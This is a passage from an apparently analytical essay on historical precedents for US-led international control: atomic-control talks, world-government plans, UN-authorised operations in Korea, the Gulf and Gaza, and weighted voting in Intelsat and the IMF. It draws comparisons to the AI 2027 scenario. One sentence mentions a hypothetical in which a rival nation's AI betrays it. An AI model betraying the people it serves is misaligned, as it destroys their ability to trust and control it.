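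Holloway's evidence suggests that neither government wanted a deal. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb and had understood that Truman would not either. Gromyko had been a participant and had Soviet policy to defend, but Truman's own words fit his account fairly well. In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm. The same month, with the talks barely under way, the United States used US Navy ships as targets in an atomic test at Bikini Atoll.

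Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several factors would probably have caused it. They also warn that historians know much more about American decisions than about Soviet ones.

Others put more of the blame on American diplomacy. Wu criticises the planners for working out what the physics required and paying little attention to what the Soviet Union could accept. Baruch may also have missed a chance to bargain when Gromyko accepted majority decisions "in appropriate cases", which could have moved the argument from the Security Council veto to the less contentious subject of the inspectors' powers. Another suggestion is that Washington could have recognised Soviet control of Eastern Europe in return for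 inspection, though Wu doesn't think anyone can prove or disprove it.

Better diplomacy would probably have made the Soviet position clearer without changing it much, because the crash programme to build a bomb was already under way. But Stalin's intention to build a bomb doesn't mean the terms were fair. A less suspicious government might also have refused to hand over its uranium first and wait for the Americans to decide when the controls were good enough. The two main explanations are compatible: the Soviet Union wanted its own bomb, and the United States would give up its bombs only under conditions that would have kept the Soviet Union from getting one.

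A few people thought the United States should use its atomic monopoly to force the Soviet Union to accept international control. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should press for this, with the threat of war if necessary. Truman's government never adopted this policy. The United States had few bombs, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe. The American lead was large enough to set the terms of an agreement, but it fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. In AI 2027, the United States is much closer to having such an advantage, and it faces a rival whose own AI betrays it.

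### The federalists in Congress and the Chicago draft

While the diplomats argued about uranium, many Americans came to think that controlling one weapon was not enough. Emery Reves's *The Anatomy of Peace*, a best-seller in 1945, argued that wars would continue as long as nations were sovereign. In a 1946 Gallup poll, 54% of Americans wanted the UN to become a world government with control over the armed forces of all countries, including their own. Several groups merged in 1947 to form the United World Federalists, which had nearly 50,000 members in 1949.

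The federalists disagreed about how much a world government should do. Most leaders of the United World Federalists wanted only the powers needed to keep the peace. A committee at the University of Chicago, led by the university's chancellor, Robert Hutchins, thought this would not work, because a world police force that did nothing about poverty or colonial rule would be protecting an unjust order that people would eventually fight to change.

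The committee published its *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* in March 1948. Its Federal Republic of the World could tax, issue money, regulate trade and supervise migration as well as control armed force. Voters would choose one delegate for every million people. The delegates would meet in nine regional groups to select a Council of 99, nine from each region and 18 from the world at large. They would also elect a President, who would share control of the armed forces with six Guardians.

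The United States had about 147 million people in 1948, so it would have had around 6% of the delegates. It was the core of one of the nine regions, and Britain and countries with similar traditions could join that region. The region was guaranteed nine of the 99 Council seats and might have won a few more at large. Americans would have had to accept taxes imposed by a Council in which nine tenths of the members could come from elsewhere. No government took the draft seriously, probably because it held to the principle that all persons count equally.

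The resolution the federalists brought to Congress in June 1949 was much more cautious. It declared that developing the UN into "a world federation open to all nations" should be a fundamental objective of American foreign policy. The federation would have limited powers, sufficient to prevent aggression by making and enforcing world law. About twenty senators and more than a hundred representatives, about a quarter of the House, eventually sponsored the resolution. The House sponsors included John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford. More than twenty state legislatures had also passed resolutions in favour of some kind of world government.

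This wide support was fairly easy to give because the resolution stated only an aim. It left open how many votes the United States would have, whether Americans would pay taxes to the federation, and what would happen if the Soviet Union stayed out. Congress could not avoid those questions once its committees held hearings in late 1949 and early 1950. Senators were considering several rival proposals, including the plan for an Atlantic union of democracies, and the supporters of one often opposed another. The State Department would not back the federation resolution, and neither house voted on it.

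In an open letter to Albert Einstein in November 1947, four leading Soviet scientists described world government as a cover for the expansion of American capitalism. Einstein answered that he understood the fear but thought the alternative to world government was worse. The scientists may have written what their government wanted. Still, the United States could count on large majorities in the UN, so their worry that a world state would be an American one had some basis.

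North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 ended the movement's influence in Congress. Americans were now fighting a Communist army, and a plan to share a government with the Soviet Union looked naive at best. Veterans' organisations and patriotic societies attacked the federalists as disloyal during the anti-Communist campaigns of the early 1950s, and many state legislatures withdrew the resolutions they had passed a few years before. Much of the movement's support had come from fear of atomic war, but after 1950 that fear led most Americans to trust rearmament and allies instead.

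### Clark and Sohn's new Charter

Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, published the most detailed plan, *World Peace Through World Law*, in 1958, when the political chance of adopting it had mostly passed. They rewrote the UN Charter article by article to create a federation with strong powers over war and armaments and few other powers.

They replaced the General Assembly's equal votes with seats based on population, within limits. The four most populous countries (China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States) would have 30 seats each. The next largest countries, such as Britain and Japan, would have about half as many, and the number would fall in steps to one for the smallest. National legislatures would choose the first representatives, and voters would gradually take over.

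In an Assembly of about 600, the United States would have had 30 seats, or roughly 5%. This was slightly less than its share of the world's people and far less than its share of the world's wealth, which was at least a quarter. The cap affected China much more, since China had over a fifth of the world's population and would also have had 5%. Clark and Sohn seem to have chosen the limits so that neither the richest nor the most populous countries could control the Assembly.

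An Executive Council of 17 members would replace the Security Council. The four largest countries would always have a member on it, but none would have a veto. Important decisions would need 12 of the 17 votes, so the United States would need five other members to join it in blocking one, whereas under the existing Charter it could do so alone.

Disarmament would begin with inspectors spending two years counting the world's weapons and forces, while countries stopped adding to them. Every country would then cut its forces by 10% of the original level each year for ten years, until it had only lightly armed police. The United States and the Soviet Union would disarm at the same rate, so neither would have to go first. This was an important improvement on both plans of 1946, and it was possible because both countries now had nuclear bombs.

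Even if all countries cut their weapons equally, cheating would become more dangerous as disarmament progressed. Twenty hidden bombs would hardly matter to a country with thousands of its own, but they could be decisive once other countries had none. Clark and Sohn therefore proposed a world police force strong enough to deal with a country that cheated. The United Nations Peace Force would have between 200,000 and 600,000 full-time volunteers and a reserve of 600,000 to 1.2 million. No country could supply more than a small percentage of the troops, so that the force would not depend on the soldiers of any great power. The force would not normally carry nuclear weapons, but it could get them from a UN agency if a country used or was about to use a hidden bomb.

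This would have reversed the position under the existing Charter, in which the UN has to borrow troops from strong members. It would also have created a new danger, because no other army could have resisted whoever gained control of the Peace Force. Clark and Sohn relied on the Council's voting rules, mixed recruitment and a wide spread of bases to prevent this. These safeguards look sensible, but nobody has tried them on a force that was the only army in the world.

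Their plan also needed the consent of the great powers. It would take effect only when five sixths of the world's countries, with five sixths of its people, had ratified it, including all four of the largest countries. After that, no member could leave. The United States would have given up its veto and the world's strongest armed forces in return for a twentieth of the seats and a promise that every other country would be disarmed too.

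Governments did take up some of these ideas. In September 1961 John McCloy, who had served on Acheson's committee in 1946, and the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin agreed on principles for complete disarmament in stages, with a UN peace force. They could not agree on inspection. McCloy wanted inspectors to check the weapons countries still had as well as those they destroyed, since otherwise nobody could know how many remained. Zorin regarded that as spying. Negotiators in Geneva worked on rival American and Soviet draft treaties the next year but got no further.

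### The campaign for a Baruch Plan for AI

Guerreschi, an activist and entrepreneur, revived the name in July 2024 when he set up the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI. It has ten member organisations and more than forty advisers, and had raised $60,000 by early 2026. It hopes to reach about a dozen people who could persuade President Trump to lead a global treaty together with Xi Jinping. The treaty would prevent anyone from building superintelligence, whereas Baruch's Authority was to lead the world in atomic research. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called the Baruch Plan an important avenue to explore, but is not a member of the coalition. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws a less hopeful lesson, that one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Private companies in several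 countries already develop AI, so an authority would have much more to take over than in 1946. The coalition's best answer to the old Soviet objection is that China would help write the terms. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that other researchers have similarly concluded that a rival is unlikely to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

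## Operations run by the United States under UN authority: Korea, the Gulf and Gaza

The closest precedents for exercising American power under the UN's name are three operations, each limited to one war or territory. The federalists never got their UN army, but within two weeks of the North Korean invasion that ruined their cause, an American general commanded troops under the UN flag. The United States later led a war against Iraq with the Security Council's permission, and Donald Trump now chairs a Board of Peace that the Council authorised to oversee Gaza.

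### Korea: the UN flag and an American general

North Korea invaded the South on June 25, 1950. The same day the Security Council, in Resolution 82, called on the North to withdraw to the 38th parallel, the line that divided the two Koreas. On June 27, in Resolution 83, it recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the attack. The Council had no troops of its own, because no state had signed an Article 43 agreement, so on July 7, in Resolution 84, it recommended that countries sending forces place them under a unified command led by the United States. It asked the United States to name the commander and authorized the commander to fly the UN flag.

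The Soviet Union could have vetoed all three resolutions, but its delegate had boycotted the Council since January because the Nationalist government, which had lost the Chinese civil war and fled to Taiwan, still held China's seat. Resolutions 83 and 84 each got exactly the seven votes it needed, including one from the Nationalists. Moscow argued that the resolutions were invalid because it had not concurred in them. In August, Stalin told the president of Czechoslovakia that he had kept the delegate away on purpose to let the Americans entangle themselves in Korea, though this may have been an excuse for a mistake.

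The United States wanted as little UN supervision as possible in Korea. When Trygve Lie, the UN Secretary-General, suggested a committee of contributing countries to coordinate their help, the Pentagon objected and the idea was dropped. The Security Council asked the United States only for reports "as appropriate". President Truman appointed General Douglas MacArthur commander. MacArthur later told senators that his connection with the UN had been largely nominal, since his orders came from the American Joint Chiefs of Staff. Truman dismissed him in April 1951 without asking the Council and replaced him with another American.

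In Korea, the United States supplied about 86% of the UN command's naval forces and 93% of its air forces. At least early in the war, it also supplied about half the ground troops, and South Korea supplied about 40%. By the armistice of July 1953, the command included about 590,000 South Koreans, 300,000 Americans and fewer than 40,000 soldiers from the fifteen other countries that sent combat units.

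Truman had ordered American aircraft and ships to help South Korea the night before the Council passed Resolution 83, so he would probably have fought without it. But the UN's backing made the war easier to defend at home. He never asked Congress to declare war, and he agreed with a reporter who called the war a police action under the United Nations.

Allies with soldiers in Korea also had some influence. In November 1950 the United States wanted to let its pilots chase enemy aircraft into China, but dropped the idea after the allied governments it consulted all objected. When Truman said that month that using the atomic bomb was under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to argue against it. But Washington did not wait for anyone on the most important decision of the autumn, which was to cross the 38th parallel. The Joint Chiefs gave MacArthur permission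 on September 27, ten days before the General Assembly endorsed the aim of a unified Korea.

The UN Command still exists under an American general, and the UN flag flies at seven bases in Japan. North Korea has often demanded that the UN dissolve the command, but in 1994 Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali replied that the Security Council had only recommended it and had never controlled it, so the decision belonged to the United States.

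### Uniting for Peace

The Soviet delegate returned on August 1, 1950, and could now veto any further Security Council action on the war. The United States turned to the General Assembly, where it had a large majority. On November 3 the Assembly passed the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. The resolution allows the Assembly to meet within 24 hours if a veto has kept the Council from dealing with a threat to peace, and to recommend measures to members, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Seven members of the Council (nine since its enlargement) or a majority of the Assembly can call the session, and nobody can veto the call.

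The Uniting for Peace procedure let the Assembly act despite a veto in the Security Council, but it did not make the Assembly's decisions binding. In February 1951 the Assembly condemned China for aggression in Korea by 44 votes to 7, and each member then decided for itself how to respond. The procedure was also useful to the United States only while it had a majority, and that majority shrank as the Assembly grew from 60 members to 193. In December 2023, four days after an American veto, an emergency session called for a ceasefire in Gaza by 153 votes to 10, with the United States voting against.

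### The Gulf: permission without a UN command

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and the Security Council imposed a trade embargo four days later. On November 29, in Resolution 678, it authorised "Member States co-operating with the Government of Kuwait" to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not withdrawn by January 15, 1991. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained.

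In the Gulf War, unlike in Korea, there was no unified command and no UN flag. The Security Council let the participating states choose their own commanders and asked them to keep it informed. General Norman Schwarzkopf led the American and other Western forces, and Prince Khalid bin Sultan of Saudi Arabia led the Arab forces. The United States sent about 540,000 troops, roughly 70% of the total. The UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, said afterwards that it had not been a UN war and that Schwarzkopf had not worn a blue helmet.

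James Baker, the American secretary of state, spent much of that November collecting votes. To satisfy the Soviet Union, he accepted the phrase "all necessary means" instead of an explicit reference to force, and a later deadline than the United States wanted. He also urged Saudi Arabia to help the failing Soviet economy, and the Gulf states offered about $4 billion in credit. China's foreign minister got a meeting with President George H. W. Bush the day after the vote, the first such visit since the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. An American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that his "no" vote would be the most expensive he ever cast, and the United States soon cut off about $70 million in aid.

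It is hard to prove that any one of these favours secured a vote, since most governments had their own reasons to oppose a larger country seizing a smaller one. But the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) that American aid to a country rises by an average of 59% when it takes one of the Council's elected seats.

In return the United States got money and a better chance of winning over Congress. The war cost the United States $61 billion, of which its allies, mainly Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany, paid about $54 billion. In January 1991 the Senate voted by only 52 to 47 to authorise Bush to use force "pursuant to" Resolution 678. Three changed votes would have defeated the motion, and several senators had cited the UN's support. Egypt had no seat on the Council, but it sent about 35,000 troops, and Washington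 forgave nearly $7 billion of its military debt.

### Gaza: a board with a very powerful chairman

In September 2025, Trump announced a twenty-point plan to end the war between Israel and Hamas, and a ceasefire began in October. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803* (2025), adopted on November 17, endorsed the plan and welcomed the Board of Peace as a "transitional administration" for Gaza until the Palestinian Authority has reformed enough to take over. The annexed plan makes Trump the Board's chairman.

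The Board is to supervise a committee of Palestinian technocrats who would run daily services. It is also to coordinate money for rebuilding and give "strategic guidance" to an International Stabilization Force. The Force is to operate under a unified command acceptable to the Board and may use "all necessary measures" to disarm armed groups and protect civilians. Contributions of troops and money are voluntary. The Council asked for a report every six months, and the authorisation expires on December 31, 2027 unless the Council acts again.

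Thirteen members voted for the resolution, none voted against it, and China and Russia abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza* (2025). China's delegate complained that the text was vague about how the Board would work and that the United States had rushed it. Russia's delegate warned that it must not become a "fig leaf for unbridled experiments" by the United States and Israel. Neither country used its veto, probably because Arab and Muslim governments had publicly endorsed the text. The American delegate had also told the Council that a vote against the resolution was "a vote to return to war".

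The Council thus approved the Board before the Board had a charter. Trump signed one at Davos on January 22, 2026, as the Better World Campaign's *The Board of Peace* (2026) recounts. Magid, in *Full text*, published the version that invited leaders received. Each member has one vote, but a majority decision needs the chairman's approval. The chairman:

- invites members, decides whether to renew their three-year terms, and can remove any member unless two thirds of the members object
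- picks and dismisses the Executive Board and can veto its decisions at any time
- creates and dissolves subsidiary bodies, and issues resolutions on the Board's behalf
- has the final say on what the charter means, and must confirm every amendment
- can dissolve the Board whenever he thinks fit.

The Board of Peace lists 28 members, including the United States, so 19 would have to object to block a member's removal. A country that pays more than $1 billion in the first year is exempt from the three-year limit on membership, but apparently the chairman could still remove it.

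The charter gives these powers to Trump by name. He loses the chair only if he resigns or if the Executive Board, whose members he picks, unanimously finds him incapacitated. His chosen successor then takes over. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that an American official confirmed Trump could stay on as chairman after leaving the White House, although a later president could appoint someone else to represent the United States. The United States could then have one of 28 votes on a board whose chairman was a private citizen with the power to overrule it. The "US control" in AI 2027 is similarly loose.

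Members can leave the Board at once by giving written notice, and it has no jurisdiction in their territory without their consent, so it does not govern its members. It is meant to govern the people of Gaza, who have no seat on it, though Israel does.

### The wider ambitions and the position in late 2026

The Security Council authorised the Board of Peace only for Gaza, but the Board's charter doesn't mention Gaza. It describes an organisation that seeks peace in any area "affected or threatened by conflict", and Trump has said the Board would take on other conflicts too. Russia asked in February how the Board would work with the Security Council, according to The Jakarta Post's *Russia questions how Trump's Board of Peace will work* (2026). The United States was then the only permanent member of the Council to have joined, and the Board's list of members still includes none of the other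 four.

Some lawyers think the Council gave away too much even in Gaza. JURIST's *A Veto You Can't See* (2026) argues that the Council lent its authority to a body that it did not create, does not staff and cannot review. "Cannot review" goes a little too far, since the Council receives reports and can let the mandate lapse. Until then, however, it can overrule the chairman only by passing a resolution, which the United States could veto. The Global's *Co-regulation or Outsourcing?* (2026) finds few safeguards in the resolution that authorized the arrangement and warns that both the UN and states acting through the Board might be legally responsible for harm.

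The global plans are mostly talk so far. The Washington Institute's *The Board of Peace* gave them minimal chances in June 2026 unless the Board first showed progress in Gaza, and it has made little. Nerozzi's *Board of Peace demands Netanyahu cease Gaza attacks killing civilians* (2026) reported that in August the Board demanded that Israel stop attacks that were killing civilians, while Israeli ministers tried to abort the whole project. A week later Israel had rejected the Board's road map. The Board answered that it did not need Israel's acceptance yet because the agreement was with Hamas, according to Nerozzi's *Board of Peace undeterred by Israel's rejection of peace plan* (2026).

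The Gaza operation did need Israel's cooperation. The Board's second report to the Council, in November, blamed both Israel and Hamas and warned that the ceasefire might collapse. Lee and Amiri (2026) reported in *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza* that Israel had still not let the technocratic committee into Gaza or made the decisions needed to deploy a Palestinian police force, which held up the Stabilization Force. Cornwell (2026) wrote in *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas* that the wider plan had stalled soon after the ceasefire began.

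On November 29 Israel agreed to admit an "initial pilot" of the Force. Its foreign minister said the next day that the troops would come from Morocco and Uganda, according to Naharnet's *Trump meets 'Board of Peace' on Gaza plan* (2026). Israel gave no starting date and said reconstruction could not begin until Hamas had disarmed. Trump has nearly complete formal control of the Board, but it waited a year for Israel, a close American ally, to agree to admit the first soldiers.

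### Constraint or cover

| | Korea, 1950–53 | Gulf, 1990–91 | Gaza, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cover | A recommendation to help South Korea | Permission to use force after a deadline | Permission for the Board and its force |
| Who controlled the command | The US president | Mainly the US president, with a parallel Saudi command | The Board must accept the command and guides the force |
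| Troops from other countries | Few, apart from South Korea's | About 30% | Morocco and Uganda named for a first pilot |
| Money | The United States paid most of the cost | Allies paid most of the American cost | Voluntary, with shortfalls |
| Local consent | South Korea asked for help | Kuwait's exiled government asked for help | Both sides accepted the plan, then disputed how to carry it out |
| End date | None | None | December 31, 2027 |

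There is a good case that UN authority constrained the United States. Baker had to bargain over the wording and deadline of Resolution 678. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later wrote that marching on Baghdad would have exceeded the UN mandate. They had other reasons to stop, including fear of a long occupation and of losing their Arab allies, so the mandate may have mattered less than they suggested, though it did give those allies a clear limit to point to.

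The argument that UN authority served as cover is stronger on the question of command. No UN body chose, instructed or dismissed a commander in Korea or the Gulf, and the Council left the choice of commander in Gaza to the Board of Peace and the participating states. The United States also made its main decisions before the Council gave its approval. Truman had already sent aircraft and ships, Bush had announced three weeks before Resolution 678 that he would nearly double American forces in the Gulf, and Trump had announced his plan seven weeks before the Council endorsed it.

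Much of the restraint came about because the United States needed other countries' troops, bases, money and votes. In the AI 2027 ending, the United States has a robot army and enormous wealth, so it would need much less from its partners, who would have less to bargain with. It might still want to use the UN's name so that other governments could more easily defend obeying it. Gaza suggests that the name does little to persuade a government with strong reasons to refuse.

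The Council also has most of its influence before it votes. Once it has given an open-ended authorisation, the Council can withdraw that authorisation only by passing another resolution, which the United States can veto. Lawyers call this a "reverse veto". In 2003, when the Council would not authorise an invasion of Iraq, the United States and Britain invaded anyway and argued that Resolution 678 still gave them permission.

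Because the Board's UN authority expires in December 2027, the United States will need a new resolution to extend it, which China or Russia could veto. Under the Board's charter, Trump must also renew the Board by November 21 of that year, or it will dissolve on the day its UN authorisation runs out.

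## Organisations in which the United States held most votes or a veto: Intelsat and the IMF

The Board of Peace gives each member one vote and its chairman a veto. A more common way to put one country in charge is to give it more votes. The United States held most of the votes in Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, from 1964 until it gave up its majority in 1973. Since the 1940s it has also had a veto, but never a majority, in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble.

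### The arithmetic of weighted voting

Suppose a member holds a share s of the votes, and a decision needs a share q. The member can pass the decision alone if s ≥ q. It can block the decision if s > 1 − q, because the others then cannot reach q without it.

Raising the voting threshold q makes decisions harder to pass and easier to block. At a threshold of 85%, a member needs 85% of the votes to pass a decision alone but only a little over 15% to block one. A country that wants to pass decisions should therefore prefer a low threshold, while one that mainly fears being outvoted should prefer a high one.

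United States control also depends heavily on how votes are allocated. The country has about 4% of the world's people, so if votes followed population, it could veto only decisions that needed more than 96% of the vote. It has roughly a quarter of the world economy at market exchange rates, so if votes followed economic size, it could veto anything that needed more than about three quarters. If votes followed AI computing power, of which it has about 70% in the AI 2027 scenario, it could pass most decisions without other members' support.

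### Intelsat's first voting rules

In 1962 Congress provided for the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with a mandate to build a global satellite system with other countries. In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries agreed on interim arrangements for Intelsat, as Hadshar (2025) recounts in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Each member's quota set its share of the satellites' cost, ownership and votes. The negotiators based the quotas on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted very long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share.

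The treaty, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the United States 61.0% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Hadshar's figure of 60.1% for the United States seems to have two digits swapped. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore never fall below 83% of 61.0%, or about 50.6%.

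Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could pass them alone. But fourteen kinds of decision needed the votes of the largest member plus 12.5 percentage points. They included the type of satellite, the budget, the charges to users, large contracts and launches. The United States held 61% of the votes at the start, so these decisions needed 73.5%, and opponents needed more than 26.5% to block one. The European members held 30.5% between them, so they could block a decision if nearly all of them voted together.

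For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches for the first global system, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so with their support the United States could then overrule all of Europe.

New members also weakened Europe's position. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, they and the three non-European allies together had 12.5%, enough for the United States to win even the most important votes without any European support. It would still have had to persuade every one of those countries, and in practice Intelsat's committee made most decisions unanimously.

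COMSAT cast the American votes and managed the system. It chose the contractors and signed the contracts, but needed the committee's approval for any contract above $500,000. Most of what the committee voted on therefore came from an American company. The US government could tell COMSAT how to vote, and according to a declassified memo in the National Archives, officials disagreed over whether it should support a plan for European regional satellites.

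### Why the United States shared the system and its allies accepted

The United States could have built the system alone. No other country had launched a communications satellite. COMSAT had raised $200 million from investors, and it had ordered the first satellite before the interim agreements existed.

The Kennedy administration wanted a quick success in space after the Soviet Union put the first man into orbit in April 1961. It also wanted to bring satellite links, and American influence with them, to developing countries before the Soviet Union could. It expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly that served only rich countries. A system that Washington imposed on other countries would have been poor propaganda. It would also have been hard to operate, because their governments had to build ground stations or let Americans build them.

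American officials expected their advantage to fade. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written for talks in Rome, said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" while the country had a monopoly of rockets and satellite technology. It predicted that the Europeans would ask for assurances about the permanent organisation, perhaps as a condition of letting COMSAT manage the interim one.

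The Europeans had thought about threatening to build a rival system, but their technology was years behind. COMSAT wanted to deal with each country separately, but they insisted on negotiating together. In March 1964 Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, reported in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* that Britain and France thought the political stake "enormous". The Europeans got a share of the ownership, free use of inventions made under Intelsat's contracts, a chance to compete for those contracts, and a written promise to renegotiate.

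The United States also sounded out the Soviet Union. According to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*, US diplomats said that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years. The Soviet Union stayed out and in 1971 founded its own organisation, Intersputnik, which remained small.

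### How the American majority ended

The interim treaty required a conference on permanent arrangements in 1969 and set January 1970 as the target for bringing them into force. However, the treaty was to stay in force until it was replaced, so the United States kept its majority throughout the talks, which lasted more than two years. The new agreement took effect in February 1973.

Abbott Washburn, one of the American negotiators, later told the COMSAT History Project that the central issue was how to internationalise an organisation that had been "very much a creature of the United States". Japan and Australia put together the compromise that ended the deadlock in 1970.

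The permanent agreement, INTELSAT (1971), based votes on each member's actual use of the satellites and updated them regularly. No governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors divided any excess equally. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes.

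With 40% of the votes, the United States held more than the third it needed to defeat a proposal by weight of votes. But the proposal still passed if every other governor supported it. To be sure of blocking it, the United States needed three other governors on its side, which was usually not hard on a board of more than twenty. Even so, it had less power than in 1964, when nothing could pass over its objection.

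COMSAT's management contract was to end six years after the agreement took effect, and an international staff under a director general would take over. Members that wanted separate satellites had to consult Intelsat first, but Intelsat could only make recommendations. As other countries used the system more, the American share of the votes fell further, to roughly a quarter by the 1980s.

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. Domestic satellites began to compete with it in the 1970s, regional systems such as Eutelsat and Arabsat in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its rules against price discrimination meant that when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor ones too. The United States had lost much of its original motive when the Cold War ended, and in 2000 Congress passed a law that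 threatened Intelsat's business in the American market unless it privatised. Intelsat privatised in 2001. By then, United States influence over it came mainly from the size of the American market.

### The American veto at the IMF

An IMF member's quota determines how much the member pays in, how much it can normally borrow, and most of its votes. Members also receive equal basic votes, which make up about 5.5% of the total and slightly raise small countries' share. This is why the United States has 17.42% of the quotas but 16.49% of the votes, according to the Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*.

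Most IMF decisions need only a majority of the votes cast, and the United States can neither pass nor block those alone. But changing quotas, expelling a member, creating more of the IMF's reserve asset and amending its founding treaty all need 85% of the total votes. A member with more than 15% can therefore block them, and only the United States has that many. Japan has 6.14% and China 6.08%.

Groups of countries can have a veto too. Germany, France, Britain and Italy together have 16.39% of the votes. Brazil, Russia, India and China have 13.52%, so they would need a few other countries to join them.

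A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to how often it affects the result. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculated the Banzhaf index for every IMF member. The index is a member's share of all the cases in which one member's departure would make a winning combination of members fail. When decisions need 50% of the votes, the American index is 23.26%, well above the country's share of the votes. When they need 85%, it drops to 2.91%, the same as for Japan, China and Germany.

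The United States scores low on the index for decisions it can veto because few combinations of members reach 85% of the votes. Most of those only just reach it, so losing Japan would also bring nearly all of them below the threshold. The index treats every combination as equally likely. In a real negotiation, most members often agree and one holds out, and only the United States can be certain of blocking a decision alone. It rarely has to, because the board usually decides by consensus, as the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision-making and governance* (2020) explains, and other members know in advance what the United States could block.

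### How the veto survived

In the 1940s the United States had about a third of the IMF's votes, and an amendment needed 80%. By the 1970s its share was falling towards 20%, where it would have lost its veto over amendments. The members then raised the requirement to 85% in an amendment that took effect in 1978. Kissack observes that the United States has kept its veto even as the thresholds have changed. Congress also authorised an increase from 80% to 85% in the votes needed for an amendment at the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group (*Title 22, §282n* of the US Code).

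The United States now has only 1.49 percentage points more of the vote than it needs to keep its veto. Whether its share should fall depends on how one measures an economy. At market exchange rates, its share of world output is larger than its share of the votes, and Steil and Walker, in *GDP-Based IMF Would Boost China's Voice . . . and America's*, found that the United States would gain more than any country except China if votes were based on output alone. The IMF's own formula also counts purchasing power, trade and reserves. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* estimated in 2023 that applying the formula would reduce the US share by about 2.5 points, enough to end its veto.

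China has the strongest complaint. It has 6.4% of the quotas, while the formula would give it 14%, according to The Jordan Times. Raghuram Rajan, a former IMF chief economist, pointed out in the IMF's *Reform or Risk Irrelevance* (2024) that Japan's quota is slightly larger than China's even though China's economy is more than four times the size of Japan's.

In 2010 the members agreed to move more than 6% of quota shares to emerging economies and other under-represented countries. The reform would cut the American share of the votes by only about a quarter of a percentage point, and the Obama administration supported it. But Congress has to approve any change in the American quota, and it did not approve this one until December 2015. Montanino (2015) writes in *Here's Why Congress' Decision to Ratify IMF Reform is Important* that by then only American approval was missing. The Atlantic Council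 (2022) calls Congress the IMF's "de facto parliament".

Some reformers have offered to protect the veto in return for progress on quotas. One proposal, published by the World Economic Forum, was to go ahead without Congress and promise not to take any decision requiring an 85% majority without American consent until the United States caught up. *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019) suggests amending the treaty to let the United States keep its veto even if its share fell below 15%. The amendment might have made a fairer division of votes easier to agree on, but it would also have given the United States a privilege that no longer depended on its contribution, much like a permanent seat on the Security Council.

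The next review of quotas ended in February 2020 without any shift, because the United States opposed one. In 2023 the members agreed to raise all quotas by 50%, which leaves the shares unchanged. Even this increase needs the consent of members with 85% of the quotas, so the United States can block it alone. The original deadline for consent was November 2024. Congress had still not approved the increase in April 2026, and in May the IMF extended the deadline again, to November 15.

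Under the principles for the next round, which the IMF (2026) published in April, reform should be "gradual" and should avoid "excessive change" in any member's quota in a single review. Some members want to postpone the round until the United States has approved the last one, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Strained multilateralism* (2026). Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026) reports that in September the finance ministers and central bank governors of the BRICS group, which includes China, India and Brazil, again demanded a stronger voice.

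### Why one dominance expired and the other lasted

| | US share of votes | Votes required | Could the US pass it alone? | Could the US block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964, ordinary decisions | 61.0% | Majority of votes cast | Yes | Yes |
| Intelsat, 1964, important decisions | 61.0% | 73.5%, or 69.5% on some after 60 days | No | Yes |
| Intelsat, from 1973, substantive decisions | 40% at most | Two thirds with four governors, or all governors but three | No | No, it needed three other governors |
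| IMF, ordinary decisions | 16.49% | Majority of votes cast | No | No |
| IMF, major decisions | 16.49% | 85% | No | Yes |

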